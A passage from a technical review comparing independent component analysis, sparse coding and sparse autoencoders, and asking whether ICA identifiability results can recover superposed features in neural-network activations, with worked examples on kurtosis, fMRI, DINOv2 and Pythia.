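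In the paper's main simulation, a parameter α moved two sources from independence, at α = 0, to pairwise mean independence, at α = 1. Before rescaling to unit variance, the final pair has a density proportional to |s₂| on the diamond |s₁| + |s₂| ≤ 1. With a million samples, the new algorithm recovered the directions at every α, while the ICA methods began to give wrong directions at about α = 0.6. The cumulants at α = 1 show why. The sources have excess kurtoses of −0.14 and −1.41, whose squares sum to 2.0. After a 45-degree rotation, both are −1.17, and the squares sum to about 2.8. Minimising the off-diagonal cumulants is equivalent to maximising this sum, so it leads away from the true sources.

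The new algorithm works poorly with more than a few sources because its search can stop at a false minimum. With 25 random starts, it failed for five sources. The number of starts it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² for n sources, so ten sources would need about a hundred million.

Ribot and colleagues also tested their algorithm on 91,648 recordings of brain activity from 64 electrodes, reduced by PCA to five dimensions. They measured the size of the entries that should be zero relative to the size of the whole tensor. Under pairwise mean independence, their algorithm reduced this ratio to 0.09, compared with 0.41 for FastICA and 0.34 for JADE. Under full independence, no method got below 0.54, so these five dimensions are evidently not a mixture of five independent sources. The weaker model fits much better partly because it requires only 20 of the 70 distinct entries to be zero, while independence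 requires 65. One recovered component did match the artefact that eye blinks leave in such recordings.

### More sources than dimensions

All these identifiability theorems assume square mixtures, and Ribot and colleagues leave the overcomplete case open. Part of that case follows from results for independent sources. κ₃(x) is a sum of rank-one terms whenever the sources' third-order cumulant tensor is diagonal, which mean independence guarantees. If all the sources are skewed, the uniqueness theorems for tensor decompositions therefore still apply, and third-order cumulants can identify as many columns as they do for independent sources. Pairwise mean independence is not enough, because it allows nonzero joint cumulants of three different sources.

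For symmetric sources, the third-order tensor is zero, and a shared scale adds cross terms to the fourth-order tensor. If a single scale affects all the sources, these terms add 3v times the squared variance of a projection to that projection's fourth cumulant. The covariance of x gives the variance, so if v is known, we can subtract the extra part and decompose the rest as usual. When different sources share different scales, as in topographic ICA, the extra part depends on the unknown columns of the mixing matrix, so we cannot simply subtract it.

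## Is ICA the same as sparse coding?

Sparse coding describes each observation as a sum of a few columns from a large dictionary. Its usual objective does not require independence, but we can derive it from the ICA model by assuming sharply peaked sources and approximating the likelihood. The two methods can still give different answers on the same data, for example when the sources are two fair coins.

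### Maximum likelihood in a square mixture

Suppose that A is square and there is no noise, and let w₁, …, wₙ be the rows of W = A⁻¹. If source j has density pⱼ, the density of x is

p(x) = |det W| p₁(w₁·x) ··· pₙ(wₙ·x).

The product is the joint density of the sources at s = Wx, and the determinant corrects for how much A stretches volumes. The average log-likelihood of W is therefore

log |det W| + Σ E[log pⱼ(wⱼ·x)].

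For the Laplace density ½exp(−|s|), log pⱼ(wⱼ·x) is −|wⱼ·x| minus a constant, so maximising the likelihood means minimising

Σ E|wⱼ·x| − log |det W|.

Without the determinant term, W = 0 would be the best solution. On whitened data, W is orthogonal and the determinant term is zero, so ICA looks for the rotation whose outputs have the smallest average absolute values. For two Laplace sources of unit variance, these averages add up to 1.41 at the true sources and 1.50 after a 45-degree rotation.

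### Replacing the likelihood by its peak

Now let there be more sources than dimensions and add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to each coordinate. Many source vectors can then explain the same x, and the likelihood has to include all of them:

p(x) = ∫ p(x given s) p(s) ds.

For Laplace sources this integral is hard to compute. The simplest approximation replaces it with the largest value of the integrand, as Lewicki and Olshausen (1999) explain in *Probabilistic framework for the adaptation and comparison of image codes*. Apart from constants, minus the logarithm of the integrand is

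‖x − As‖²/(2σ²) + θ Σ|sⱼ|,

where θ sets how narrow the Laplace density is. Minimising this over A, and over the source values of every sample, is the sparse coding method of Bruno Olshausen and David Field, with a squared error and a sparsity penalty. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used it to explain how cells in the visual cortex respond to images. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, had already given the maximum-likelihood interpretation and related the method to Infomax, an ICA algorithm that Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski published in 1995.

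The height of a peak does not determine the area under it, and this matters most for the lengths of the columns. With one source, one observation and no noise, x = as, and the average log-likelihood of a positive a is

−log(2a) − E|x|/a,

which is largest at a = E|x|. The peak approximation drops the first term. What remains keeps improving as a grows, so a has no finite best value. The same happens with a matrix: doubling every column and halving every source leaves the error unchanged and halves the penalty. Olshausen and Field therefore had to rescale the columns during training to keep the variance of the source values at the level the prior requires.

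The approximation also treats uncertain source values as certain. The exact gradient of the log-likelihood averages (x − As)sᵀ/σ² over all plausible values of s, whereas sparse coding uses only the most probable one. In the earlier example with x = (2, 2), s₃ could plausibly be 0.5 or 2.5, but training would treat it as exactly 2. Lewicki and Sejnowski write in *Learning nonlinear overcomplete representations for efficient coding* that the peak approximation tends to break down when there is little noise or when the sources greatly outnumber the dimensions.

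### Putting the volume back

Lewicki and Sejnowski instead approximate the integrand by a Gaussian centred on its peak ŝ, which they can integrate exactly:

log p(x) ≈ constant − ‖x − Aŝ‖²/(2σ²) + log p(ŝ) − ½ log det H.

Here H = AᵀA/σ² + D, where D is diagonal, with entries equal to minus the second derivatives of the log source densities at ŝ. The term −½ log det H measures the width of the peak. If A is square and the noise is weak, AᵀA/σ² dominates H, and this term becomes −log |det A| plus a constant. Here −log |det A| is the log |det W| term of ordinary ICA, which the peak approximation leaves out.

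The corresponding learning rule changes A in proportion to the average of

(x − Aŝ)ŝᵀ − AH⁻¹.

Lewicki and Olshausen point out that the first part is Olshausen and Field's rule. The second part shrinks the columns, which makes the separate rescaling step unnecessary.

The logarithm of a Laplace source's density has a corner at zero and is straight everywhere else, so H would have no inverse when there are more sources than dimensions. Lewicki and Sejnowski replace |s| with a smooth function whose slope is tanh(βs), where β is large. The width of the Gaussian then depends on β. For x = (2, 2) with no noise and θ = 1, β = 100 gives s₃ a standard deviation of about 0.07, while the true value is about 0.75. The approximation controls the column lengths, but the Gaussian's width is not a calibrated measure of uncertainty.

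*Learning Sparse Codes with a Mixture-of-Gaussians Prior* uses a different source density, in which a hidden state selects one of two or three Gaussians for each source. The integral can be computed exactly for each combination of states, but m sources with two states each have 2ᵐ combinations.

In tests with three and four sources mixed into two observations, Lewicki and Sejnowski's algorithm recovered the directions of all the columns, usually within 20 iterations. It recovered the lengths less accurately, which Lewicki and Sejnowski suggest may be due to the approximation. They also fitted 128 columns to speech segments of 64 samples each. Encoding speech with the learned columns took an estimated 2.19 bits per sample, compared with 3.86 for a Fourier dictionary of the same size. This shows that the model compresses speech well, but speech has no known columns to compare the learned ones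 with.

### Reconstruction ICA and sparse autoencoders

Another way to extend ICA keeps the linear outputs wⱼ·x but allows more of them than x has dimensions. Niinimäki (2010), in *Overcomplete models & Lateral interactions and Feedback*, defines a density proportional to the product of the pⱼ(wⱼ·x). W is no longer square and has no determinant, so the density needs a normalising constant instead, which is extremely hard to compute. The outputs are also no longer estimates of independent sources.

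In 2011, Le, Karpenko and colleagues avoided the normalising constant by adding a reconstruction error (*ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*). Their method, reconstruction ICA, leads directly to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the table, W has m rows, f is a nonlinear function, b and c are learned offsets, and G is a smooth version of the absolute value, such as log cosh.

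| Method | Quantity to minimise, averaged over samples | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| ICA on whitened data | Σ G(wⱼ·x) | WWᵀ = I |
| Reconstruction ICA | λ‖WᵀWx − x‖² + Σ G(wⱼ·x) | none if m ≤ n |
| Sparse autoencoder | λ‖f(Wᵀf(Wx + b) + c) − x‖² + Σ G(wⱼ·x) | none |
| Sparse coding | λ‖Wᵀz − x‖² + Σ G(zⱼ), choosing z for each sample | limited row lengths |

(This is the form of SAE that Le and colleagues consider. Many SAEs use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, apply f only in the encoder, and place the penalty on its output.)

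For whitened data, the average reconstruction error of reconstruction ICA is ‖WᵀW − I‖², the sum of the squared entries of WᵀW − I. Expanding the squares shows that this differs from ‖WWᵀ − I‖² only by the constant n − m. Therefore, if m is at most n, a very large λ forces the rows of W to be orthonormal, and the method becomes ordinary ICA.

If m exceeds n, the rows cannot all be perpendicular, but WᵀW = I is still possible. One solution has n perpendicular rows and sets the others to zero, which wastes the extra rows. Le and colleagues add a constraint on the row lengths to prevent this. On 20,000 image patches of 16 by 16 pixels, their method learned six times as many features as dimensions in about an hour. Score matching, an earlier technique that also avoids the normalising constant, took two days.

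Le and colleagues also prove that SAEs are equivalent to reconstruction ICA when f is linear and the offsets are zero, and that sparse coding is equivalent to it when z equals Wx and the limit on row lengths is dropped. These conditions remove the nonlinearity that makes the two methods useful for overcomplete mixtures. For example, if W has three rows of equal length in the plane, along lines 60 degrees apart, an observation along the first row produces one output at full size and two at half size, even though a single feature explains it completely. A linear encoder cannot remove the two smaller outputs, but an SAE can use its offsets to set them to zero, and sparse coding can find the single feature by optimisation.

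### Where the methods disagree

For two fair coins, ICA and sparse coding give different answers even without noise. Rotating the coins by 45 degrees gives two dependent outputs, and in each sample exactly one of them is zero. ICA should return the coins, which are independent. Sparse coding selects the rotated pair because its average absolute values have a lower sum, 1.41 compared with 2 for the coins.

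Minimising the ICA formula in the table would also give the rotated pair, because the average of log cosh is 0.434 for a coin and 0.389 for a rotated output. FastICA returns the coins because it maximises the squared difference from the Gaussian value, 0.375, whether the average is above or below it. So Le and colleagues' proof connects sparse coding to a version of ICA that searches only for sparse, super-Gaussian sources. ICA in general can also recover sub-Gaussian sources, such as coins and uniform variables.

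Sparse coding does not need independence. If three sources enter two dimensions and only one is active at a time, the observations fall on three lines, each running along one column of the mixing matrix. The sources are dependent, because when one is active the others are not. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, also rely on sparsity to recover the features of neural networks, citing compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse vectors from few measurements. But that theory assumes the columns are known, so learning them requires a further argument.

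ICA algorithms can often find sparse sources even when they are dependent. Suppose two sources are never active together and each is active in a share p of the samples, with values ±1/√p. Each source then has excess kurtosis 1/p − 3, and their 45-degree mixtures have 1/(2p) − 3. At p = 0.01 these are 97 and 47, so a search for the largest absolute kurtosis finds the true sources. Above p = 1/4, the search returns the mixtures instead. At p = 1/2, for example, the kurtoses are −1 and −2, and the mixtures are two independent variables, each equally likely to be +1 or −1.

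### Independence or sparsity in brain scans?

Functional MRI (fMRI) measures brain activity through blood flow in small volumes called voxels. Researchers usually apply ICA with the voxels as samples, so each source is a map of activity across the brain. There is no physical reason for these maps to be independent. Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009) argued in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence* that the ICA algorithms Infomax and FastICA succeed because the maps are sparse.

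Their simulations used two artificial maps on a 100 by 100 grid, each with an active rectangle of high values on a background of low values. The maps were independent when the rectangles overlapped by exactly the amount expected by chance. When the rectangles covered 15 and 20 per cent of the grid, both algorithms failed on independent maps in one of the settings, but succeeded when the rectangles were moved apart, which made the maps dependent. When the rectangles covered 4 and 5 per cent, both algorithms succeeded whatever the overlap.

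Daubechies and colleagues then scanned three people as they watched two flashing wedges, each covering 120 degrees of a disc. The wedges are independent within the disc when they overlap by 40 degrees, since 40/120 = 120/360. The algorithms did not perform noticeably better at this overlap. In most cases they did better when the analysis covered more of the brain, which made the active areas a smaller share of the voxels.

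Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) replied in *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence* that the failures had a simpler cause: the default versions of Infomax and FastICA are poorly suited to sources whose density has two peaks and almost no excess kurtosis. A source is the whole map, including its background, and the maps with medium and large rectangles have such densities. They drew new independent samples with the same source densities and added two more algorithms, a version of Infomax for sub-Gaussian sources and the more flexible ICA-EBM. The table gives the average error on a scale from 0 to 1, where they count values below 0.1 as good.

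| Active area | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Default Infomax | Sub-Gaussian Infomax | ICA-EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4% and 5%) | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Medium (15% and 20%) | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Large (48% and 50%) | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The large rectangles are the best evidence for the reply. About half of each map is active, so neither map is sparse, but an algorithm that suits their densities separates them almost perfectly. The very large rectangles, which Calhoun and colleagues emphasize more, are less convincing. The default algorithms did best on them although most of each map was active. But if nearly all of a map is active, background values are rare, and the map is sparse when measured from its typical value instead of from the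 background.

The two sides also disagreed about an example in which each observation lies mostly along one of two directions. In every sample, one source comes from a wide Gaussian and the other from a Gaussian a tenth as wide. Daubechies and colleagues called these components Gaussian and attributed ICA's success in separating them to sparsity. Calhoun and colleagues correctly replied that each source's distribution is a mixture of two Gaussians, with an excess kurtosis of about 3. But Daubechies and colleagues were right that the sources are dependent, since a wide draw for one means a narrow draw for the other. If each source is the wide one half of the time, their 45-degree mixture is exactly Gaussian, because its variance is the same in every sample. An algorithm that looks for non-Gaussian directions therefore finds the sources rather than this mixture, even though the sources are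 dependent.

So the simulations don't support the claim that ICA selects for sparsity in general. ICA's success on brain scans also doesn't show that the underlying maps are independent, because the default algorithms can find sparse maps that aren't independent. On real fMRI scans, Daubechies and colleagues found that a more flexible ICA algorithm did worse than the default ones, but Calhoun and colleagues cite later studies in which flexible algorithms did better.

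### Independence between image patches

Training an SAE on many activations introduces a different independence assumption. The objective sums a separate error and penalty for each activation. If we read this sum as a log probability, the prior for all the source values is a product with one factor per activation. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) argues that this prior is wrong for images. A vision network typically computes one activation for each small patch of an image, and neighbouring patches often show the same object. But shuffling the patches doesn't change the SAE objective, so the objective does not favour a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

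This is independence between samples, whereas ICA assumes independence between the sources within one sample. Dependence between patches does not change the distribution of a single activation, so it does not affect whether that distribution identifies A. By ignoring this dependence, the SAE loses the kind of information that can separate even Gaussian sources when they vary differently over time or space.

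Mencattini and colleagues first checked that the activations of DINOv2, a widely used vision network, are spatially dependent. A patch's neighbours predicted its activation better than the same number of random patches from the same image. They then built Spatial-SAE, which splits each patch's source values into two parts. The encoder estimates a smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone, and a local part from what the smooth part doesn't explain. The training objective penalises differences between the smooth parts of neighbouring patches and encourages contrast between their local parts.

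A test on synthetic images with known features compared Spatial-SAE with standard SAEs, using 300 matched runs for each of four ways of enforcing sparsity. For three of the four, Spatial-SAE was more accurate in every run at identifying where features were active, and for the other it was more accurate in 85 per cent of runs. Its reconstruction was always worse with three of the sparsity methods and always better with one. Removing only the spatial penalty made the features less accurate, so the split into two parts does not explain the whole improvement. The synthetic images did not follow the model's prior exactly, but they combined smooth and local features, which suits the method.

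DINOv2's true features are unknown, so Mencattini and colleagues used labelled photographs. For each labelled class, they took the single feature that detected it best and compared its accuracy with that of a linear classifier trained on the activations. With TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of features active, the spatial penalty raised this relative score from 57.5 to 65.4 per cent. It also raised a measure of how consistently the features followed the boundaries of labelled regions from 15.5 to 25.9. The first result is stronger evidence, because the penalty directly encourages this consistency. Reconstruction was worse with the penalty, especially for fine detail. The gap in the share of variance explained grew from 0.11 at low spatial frequencies to 0.37 at high ones.

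These results support using spatial information to find visual features, but they don't show that the independence prior alone causes the fragmentation. In the DINOv2 comparison, Spatial-SAE differed from the standard SAEs in both its prior and its encoder, which had access to neighbouring patches. Mencattini and colleagues also name a second cause of fragmentation. At a fixed level of sparsity, a dictionary of fragments can sometimes reconstruct activations better than a dictionary of whole concepts.

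## Can features in superposition be treated as independent sources?

A layer in superposition is an overcomplete mixture by definition. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, write its activation as a matrix times a longer vector of feature values, which is the model x = As with m greater than n. The terms match one for one:

| In the mixture | In the network |
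|---|---|
| observed vector x | activation |
| n | width of the layer |
| column aⱼ | direction of feature j |
| source sⱼ | value of feature j on this input, usually zero |
| m greater than n | more features than dimensions |

If the ICA theorems applied, the distribution of activations would determine every feature's direction, and nobody would have to judge which directions look interpretable. Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem would require the following:

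- The activation is exactly a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value.
- The feature values are independent of one another.
- No feature value is Gaussian.
- No two directions are collinear.

The theorem doesn't require feature values to be recoverable from x, but interpretability researchers usually do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a specified type of decoder can recover each value to a specified accuracy.

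### Linearity and collinear directions

There is decent evidence that representations are approximately linear. Klindt and colleagues added a vision network's representations of an elephant and of a pink ball, and the sum was close to the network's representation of an image containing both. Across ten such examples, the sum was significantly closer than a baseline, while adding the raw pixels showed no such effect. However, Shi and colleagues cite language models in which some quantities vary along curves and some concepts take up several dimensions.

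If we give a curve several sources, it can still fit the form As, but the sources are then dependent. For example, a network trained on modular addition stores the sine and cosine of an angle for each number, which are the coordinates of a point on a circle. Prieto and colleagues found both values linearly represented in the network's embeddings. If the angles are spread evenly, ICA can find the plane containing the circle but, as before, has almost no information to determine the axes within it.

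*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) gives theoretical conditions under which a network's activations should be linear in the sources. It studies networks trained to predict labels whose log probabilities depend linearly on the sources, up to normalisation. If the last layer has at least as many dimensions as there are source combinations that matter for the labels, the part of the best activation that affects the output is linear in the sources. With fewer dimensions, the best activation is generally nonlinear. In the paper's simulations with eight relevant combinations, a nonlinear encoder beat a linear one at widths below eight, and both reached near-zero error at widths of eight or more.

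Independent Gaussian noise leaves the mixing-matrix columns of non-Gaussian sources identifiable. But where a network's activations are not a linear mixture of its features, the network computes the nonlinear remainder from the same input as the features, so the remainder will usually depend on them and cannot be treated as independent noise.

Features can also lie along collinear directions. In a toy experiment by Prieto and colleagues, an autoencoder with a ReLU (a function that sets negative values to zero) compressed 12 features with cyclic correlations. At widths from 6 to 10, it stored them in opposite pairs, with one feature along a direction d and the other along −d. ICA treats each pair as a single source, equal to the difference of the two values. This does little harm if the features are never negative and rarely active together, because the sign of the difference then shows which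 one is active. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) cites a finding that trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionaries often contain a direction and its near opposite, because the usual SAE allows only positive values.

### What the fourth cumulant could determine at width 768

Suppose for now that all the assumptions hold. At n = 768, the width of GPT-2 Small, the fourth-order cumulant tensor has

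C(771, 4) = 14,609,031,360

distinct entries, which would take about 117 gigabytes to store in double precision. Dividing by 768 gives 19,022,176.25. By the generic theorem for symmetric tensors, the fourth cumulants therefore determine up to 19,022,176 generic directions, or nearly 25,000 per dimension. Third cumulants would determine up to 98,688, if all the features are skewed. Nelson and colleagues use dictionaries of only 4,096 directions at this width, so the number of features is not what stands in the way.

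The restriction to generic directions matters more, because a trained network doesn't draw its directions at random, and if even three features lie in a common plane, the fourth-order tensor no longer determines the directions uniquely. Kruskal's condition applies to any set of directions in which every 768 are linearly independent, but it guarantees uniqueness for at most 1,534 directions. The algorithms that work from this tensor also handle far fewer than 19 million directions. The subspace power method, for instance, works only when m is at most 294,528.

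Before we subtract the covariance terms, the tensor estimated from a finite sample is an average of rank-one tensors, one for each activation. A million activations in general position give a million rank-one terms, which is well below 19 million, so the same theorem makes this decomposition unique. An exact decomposition would therefore return the activations themselves. To find features, an algorithm has to use far fewer terms than there are activations, which makes the fit approximate.

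### How superposition hides non-Gaussianity

Sparse features are strongly non-Gaussian, but a projection of the activation adds many of them together. The projection's excess kurtosis is the sum of the features' excess kurtoses, each multiplied by the square of that feature's share of the projection's variance. A feature that supplies a tenth of the variance therefore contributes only a hundredth of its excess kurtosis.

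A binary feature that is active on 1 per cent of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 95. Suppose there are 7,680 such features, all independent, with equal variance and random directions in 768 dimensions. Along the direction of one feature, that feature contributes a variance of 1 and the others together contribute about 10. The feature therefore accounts for about 1/11 of the variance, and the excess kurtosis drops to about 0.82. Along a random direction, the excess kurtosis is about 0.04.

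The best linear readout does slightly better than the feature's own direction, because it cancels part of the interference. The table gives the excess kurtosis for different numbers of features, all active 1 per cent of the time:

| Features in 768 dimensions | Feature's own direction | Best linear readout | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 10.6 | 23.8 | 0.19 |
| 7,680 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
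| 76,800 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.004 |

With 7,680 features, the gap between 0.98 and 0.04 is easy to measure if the features' directions are already known. Finding those directions is harder, because a single whitened observation adds about n²/N to the average fourth power along its own direction. With a million activations this is 0.59, so a true feature barely stands out from the best accidental directions.

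Rarer features are not necessarily easier to find. A binary feature active on 0.1 per cent of inputs has an excess kurtosis of 995. If it were among the 7,680 features above and had the same variance as the rest, the excess kurtosis along its own direction would be about 8.3. But to have that variance, it must be about three times as strong as the others when active. If it is only equally strong, it has a tenth of their variance, and the excess kurtosis along its direction is about 0.14.

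All this assumes that the directions are as spread out as random ones, which may not be true. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned an SAE with 65,536 features on the language model Gemma 2 2B, and its directions overlapped most when no penalty pushed them apart. More overlap means more interference along each feature's direction, so the feature itself makes up a smaller share of the total along that direction.

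A binary feature active on about 21 per cent of inputs has zero excess kurtosis, so it contributes nothing to the fourth-order cumulant tensor. Its skewness of 1.4 makes it clearly non-Gaussian, however, and it does appear in the third-order tensor. FastICA with its usual symmetric contrasts would not make use of this skewness.

Perhaps few features of this kind end up in superposition. Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Scherlis and co-authors (2022), with independent features and a quadratic objective, in which features share dimensions only if their excess kurtosis is positive. Features with negative excess kurtosis each get a whole dimension or none. For binary features, the boundary is the same 21 per cent. Trained language models may not follow this rule.

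Second-order comparisons between networks have a similar problem. Liu and colleagues derive the value of linear CKA, a common similarity score, for two networks that represent the same features along independent random directions. With 7,680 features in 768 dimensions, their formula gives only about 0.09, even though the features are identical.

### Features that occur together

Independence is the least plausible assumption for language. A text that mentions December is more likely than most to mention Christmas.

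Consider two binary features that are each active on 10 per cent of inputs and are active together on 5 per cent. If they were independent, they would occur together on 1 per cent. Their covariance is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, each has variance 0.09, and their correlation is 0.44. ICA with as many components as dimensions returns uncorrelated outputs, so it cannot return both features, however much data it has. (Weakening independence to pairwise mean independence would not help, since that also implies zero correlation.)

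This need not be a disaster. There is an uncorrelated pair of outputs in which each has a correlation of 0.97 with its feature. But an algorithm that maximises kurtosis has no reason to choose that pair. If the layer contains only these two features in two dimensions, the excess kurtoses are:

| Output | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| either feature | 5.11 |
| closest uncorrelated pair | 5.29 each |
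| sum of the features | 5.39 |
| difference of the features | 7.00 |

The sum and the difference of the two features are uncorrelated and are the two maxima, while the features are minima. ICA would therefore return one component for how many of the two features are active and another for which one is active alone. Both components describe the data well, and people might find them interpretable, but they aren't the original features.

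When the correlation is weaker, with a joint rate below about 3.8 per cent, each feature is a maximum again. At a joint rate of 3 per cent, the correlation is 0.22, and a search that finds one direction at a time can return one of the features exactly. Its next output is then the other feature minus 0.22 times the first.

Overcomplete methods allow correlated outputs, but they require the features' own cumulant tensor to be diagonal, and co-occurrence makes off-diagonal entries nonzero. In the example with a 5 per cent joint rate, each feature has a third cumulant of 0.072, and the cross-cumulants are 0.032. Even if the two features have perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third-order tensor has exactly one decomposition into two terms, with directions proportional to (1, 0.34) and (0.34, 1), each 19 degrees from the true one. The user gets no sign of this error, because the decomposition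 is unique and fits the exact tensor perfectly.

In the extreme case, two features always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no unsupervised reconstruction objective can then reliably separate them without further assumptions. ICA can't separate them either if their values are always equal, because together they only add a multiple of the sum of their directions to the activation.

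One could group correlated features and require independence only between groups, as independent subspace analysis does. But this would not identify the individual feature directions within each group, and in language the groups would probably be very large.

### How correlations shape the directions

ICA treats the mixing matrix and the source distribution as separate unknowns, with neither constraining the other. But a neural network learns its mixing matrix during training, and Prieto and colleagues show that the matrix it learns depends on which features occur together.

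In one experiment, autoencoders learned to compress lists of which words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. Each list covers the 10,000 most frequent words after removing very common ones, and the compressed layer has up to 1,000 dimensions. The true features are known because they are the presence or absence of each word. Correlated features can help to reconstruct one another. If "December" often appears with "Christmas", giving them overlapping directions makes the interference useful. This differs from the usual picture of superposition, in which overlap between features is harmful and training should spread their directions apart.

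At a width of 200, related words formed clear clusters. The clusters faded at a width of 800 but returned when training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The months formed a circle in the two directions where their embeddings varied most, matching the pattern in which neighbouring months appear together. The twelve directions can't all lie in that plane, since a linear decoder recovered the months with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.98. Still, clusters and circles are very different from the generic directions in the uniqueness theorems. When directions lie in or near a common plane, low-order cumulants give little information about where each one points.

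The word "Beatles" fits the idea of a source with its own direction less well. When it was the only word present, the network hardly reconstructed it. In real passages, its R² was above 0.5 because the band members' surnames and other related words helped predict it, and context improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the samples that contained the word. Much of the decoder's output for "Beatles" is thus inferred from other features, so it would be a mistake to search the activations for a strong independent contribution from this word.

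A word's frequency also affects whether it can be decoded linearly. In a model of width 800, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. These models are autoencoders trained on word lists and are much simpler than language models, but the correlations in their data come from real text, and the same correlations occur in the data language models are trained on.

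### What recent theorems assume in place of independence

Some theory of SAEs assumes that features are independent. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models them as independent and identically distributed, each zero with a fixed probability. Even then, according to Shi and colleagues' summary, the best SAE recovers the true features only under stringent sparsity conditions. Most recent identifiability results instead assume that at most k features are active at once.

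| Result | Assumptions about the features | Assumptions about the directions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klindt and colleagues | at most k active | suitable for compressed sensing, with n above order k log(m/k) | sparse coding can recover the values |
| *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* | at most k active, and every set of k possible | every 2k linearly independent | the data determine A up to order and scale |
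| Nelson and colleagues | k active, in sufficiently varied combinations | nearly perpendicular within the combinations that occur | two SAEs with low error nearly agree |
| Zhou and Klindt | at most k active | every 2k linearly independent, in a wide enough last layer | the last layer determines the values once A is known |

A strict limit on how many features can be active at once is incompatible with independence. If m features are independent and each is sometimes active, all m are occasionally active together. So the sparse theorems describe a different set of models rather than weakening the ICA assumptions. In these models, features may be correlated, but dense inputs never occur.

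Sparsity helps much more with reading the features' values. In the earlier example, about k = 77 of the m = 7,680 features are active at a time, so k log(m/k) is about 354. This is below the layer's width of 768, so the layer is wide enough for sparse recovery, ignoring constant factors. By contrast, the best linear readout explains only a tenth of each feature's variance.

Klindt and colleagues combine this with a theorem that classifiers represent their sources linearly. They acknowledge that the assumptions behind the two steps don't fully match. The linearity theorem assumes as many sources as dimensions and places them on a sphere, whereas the sparse step assumes more sources than dimensions and no sphere. Zhou and Klindt remove much of this mismatch with a linearity result that allows more sources than dimensions and almost any source distribution. Their guarantee applies to the last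 layer, though, and learning A from activations alone remains hard. In their simulations, recovery was nearly perfect when the algorithm could learn from the true source values. Without those values, the average correlation with the true sources was about 0.86 when only one source was active at a time, and it fell as more became active.

Chandler Squires and Pradeep Ravikumar do identify A itself in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*. Their result requires every combination of k features to have positive probability. With 4,096 features and 40 active, there are about 10⁹⁶ combinations, and many features exclude each other. For example, a passage can't be both entirely in French and entirely in German.

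Nelson and colleagues avoid this by requiring their condition on the directions to hold only for combinations that occur. They still need any two features to sometimes occur apart. Their definition of identifiability is also weaker, because it requires only that independent training runs agree. Two runs could agree on the wrong features, but if they disagree, at least one must be wrong.

They tested this on activations from layer 12 of the language model Pythia-160M. After matching the directions from different runs, they measured the average cosine similarity and how far the sets of active features overlapped:

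| Variant | Squared error | Similarity of directions | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| values of either sign | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| plus a penalty on overlapping directions | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| plus a more powerful encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last variant was almost perfectly stable on synthetic data built from random directions, with scores above 0.99 on both measures. On Pythia it had the lowest error but the worst stability. Nelson and colleagues attribute the instability to the optimisation. It could also be explained if Pythia's activations are not sums of a few features from a fixed dictionary, in which case there is no single right answer for the runs to converge on.

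None of the theorems can rule that out. Klindt and colleagues call the assumption of a generative model "somewhat controversial". Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their own theory is whether a true sparse process exists, which perhaps no data will settle.

### Identified features and used features

Even if ICA or an SAE recovered the true generative model of a layer's activations, the network might not use the features in that model.

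Deleting the later weights that read one feature's direction in a trained network doesn't change the activations at the earlier layer. Any method that uses only the distribution of those activations will therefore return the same features as before, including the one the network no longer uses. Such unused features could also occur without anyone deleting weights, because Zhou and Klindt's theorem doesn't constrain the part of the last layer that doesn't affect the output.

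Information can be readable from a network even if the network was never trained to compute it. Shi and colleagues cite a proof that, in suitable random networks with one hidden layer, a linear map can read off whether any given pair of input features is active together. They therefore treat the presence of a feature and its role in the computation as separate claims, and supporting the claim about its role requires an intervention.

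Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the direction from one American city to another, and found the cities' coordinates in its embeddings. Accuracy was 98 per cent with the full embeddings, 93 per cent when they kept only the dimensions that hold the coordinates, and 22 per cent when they removed only those dimensions. This shows that the network uses that subspace, but not that it uses any particular pair of axes within it.

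Miller and colleagues exchanged individual SAE features. When they replaced the feature for the name Mike with one for the prefix "aqua", the model correctly solved the same arithmetic problem, but about Aquaman. However, they had first fine-tuned the language model with the SAE built into it, so that all information at that layer passed through the SAE's features. The adapted model clearly uses these features, but the result is weaker evidence that the original model did, since it could have done its arithmetic along other directions.

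## What has ICA found in word embeddings and language models?

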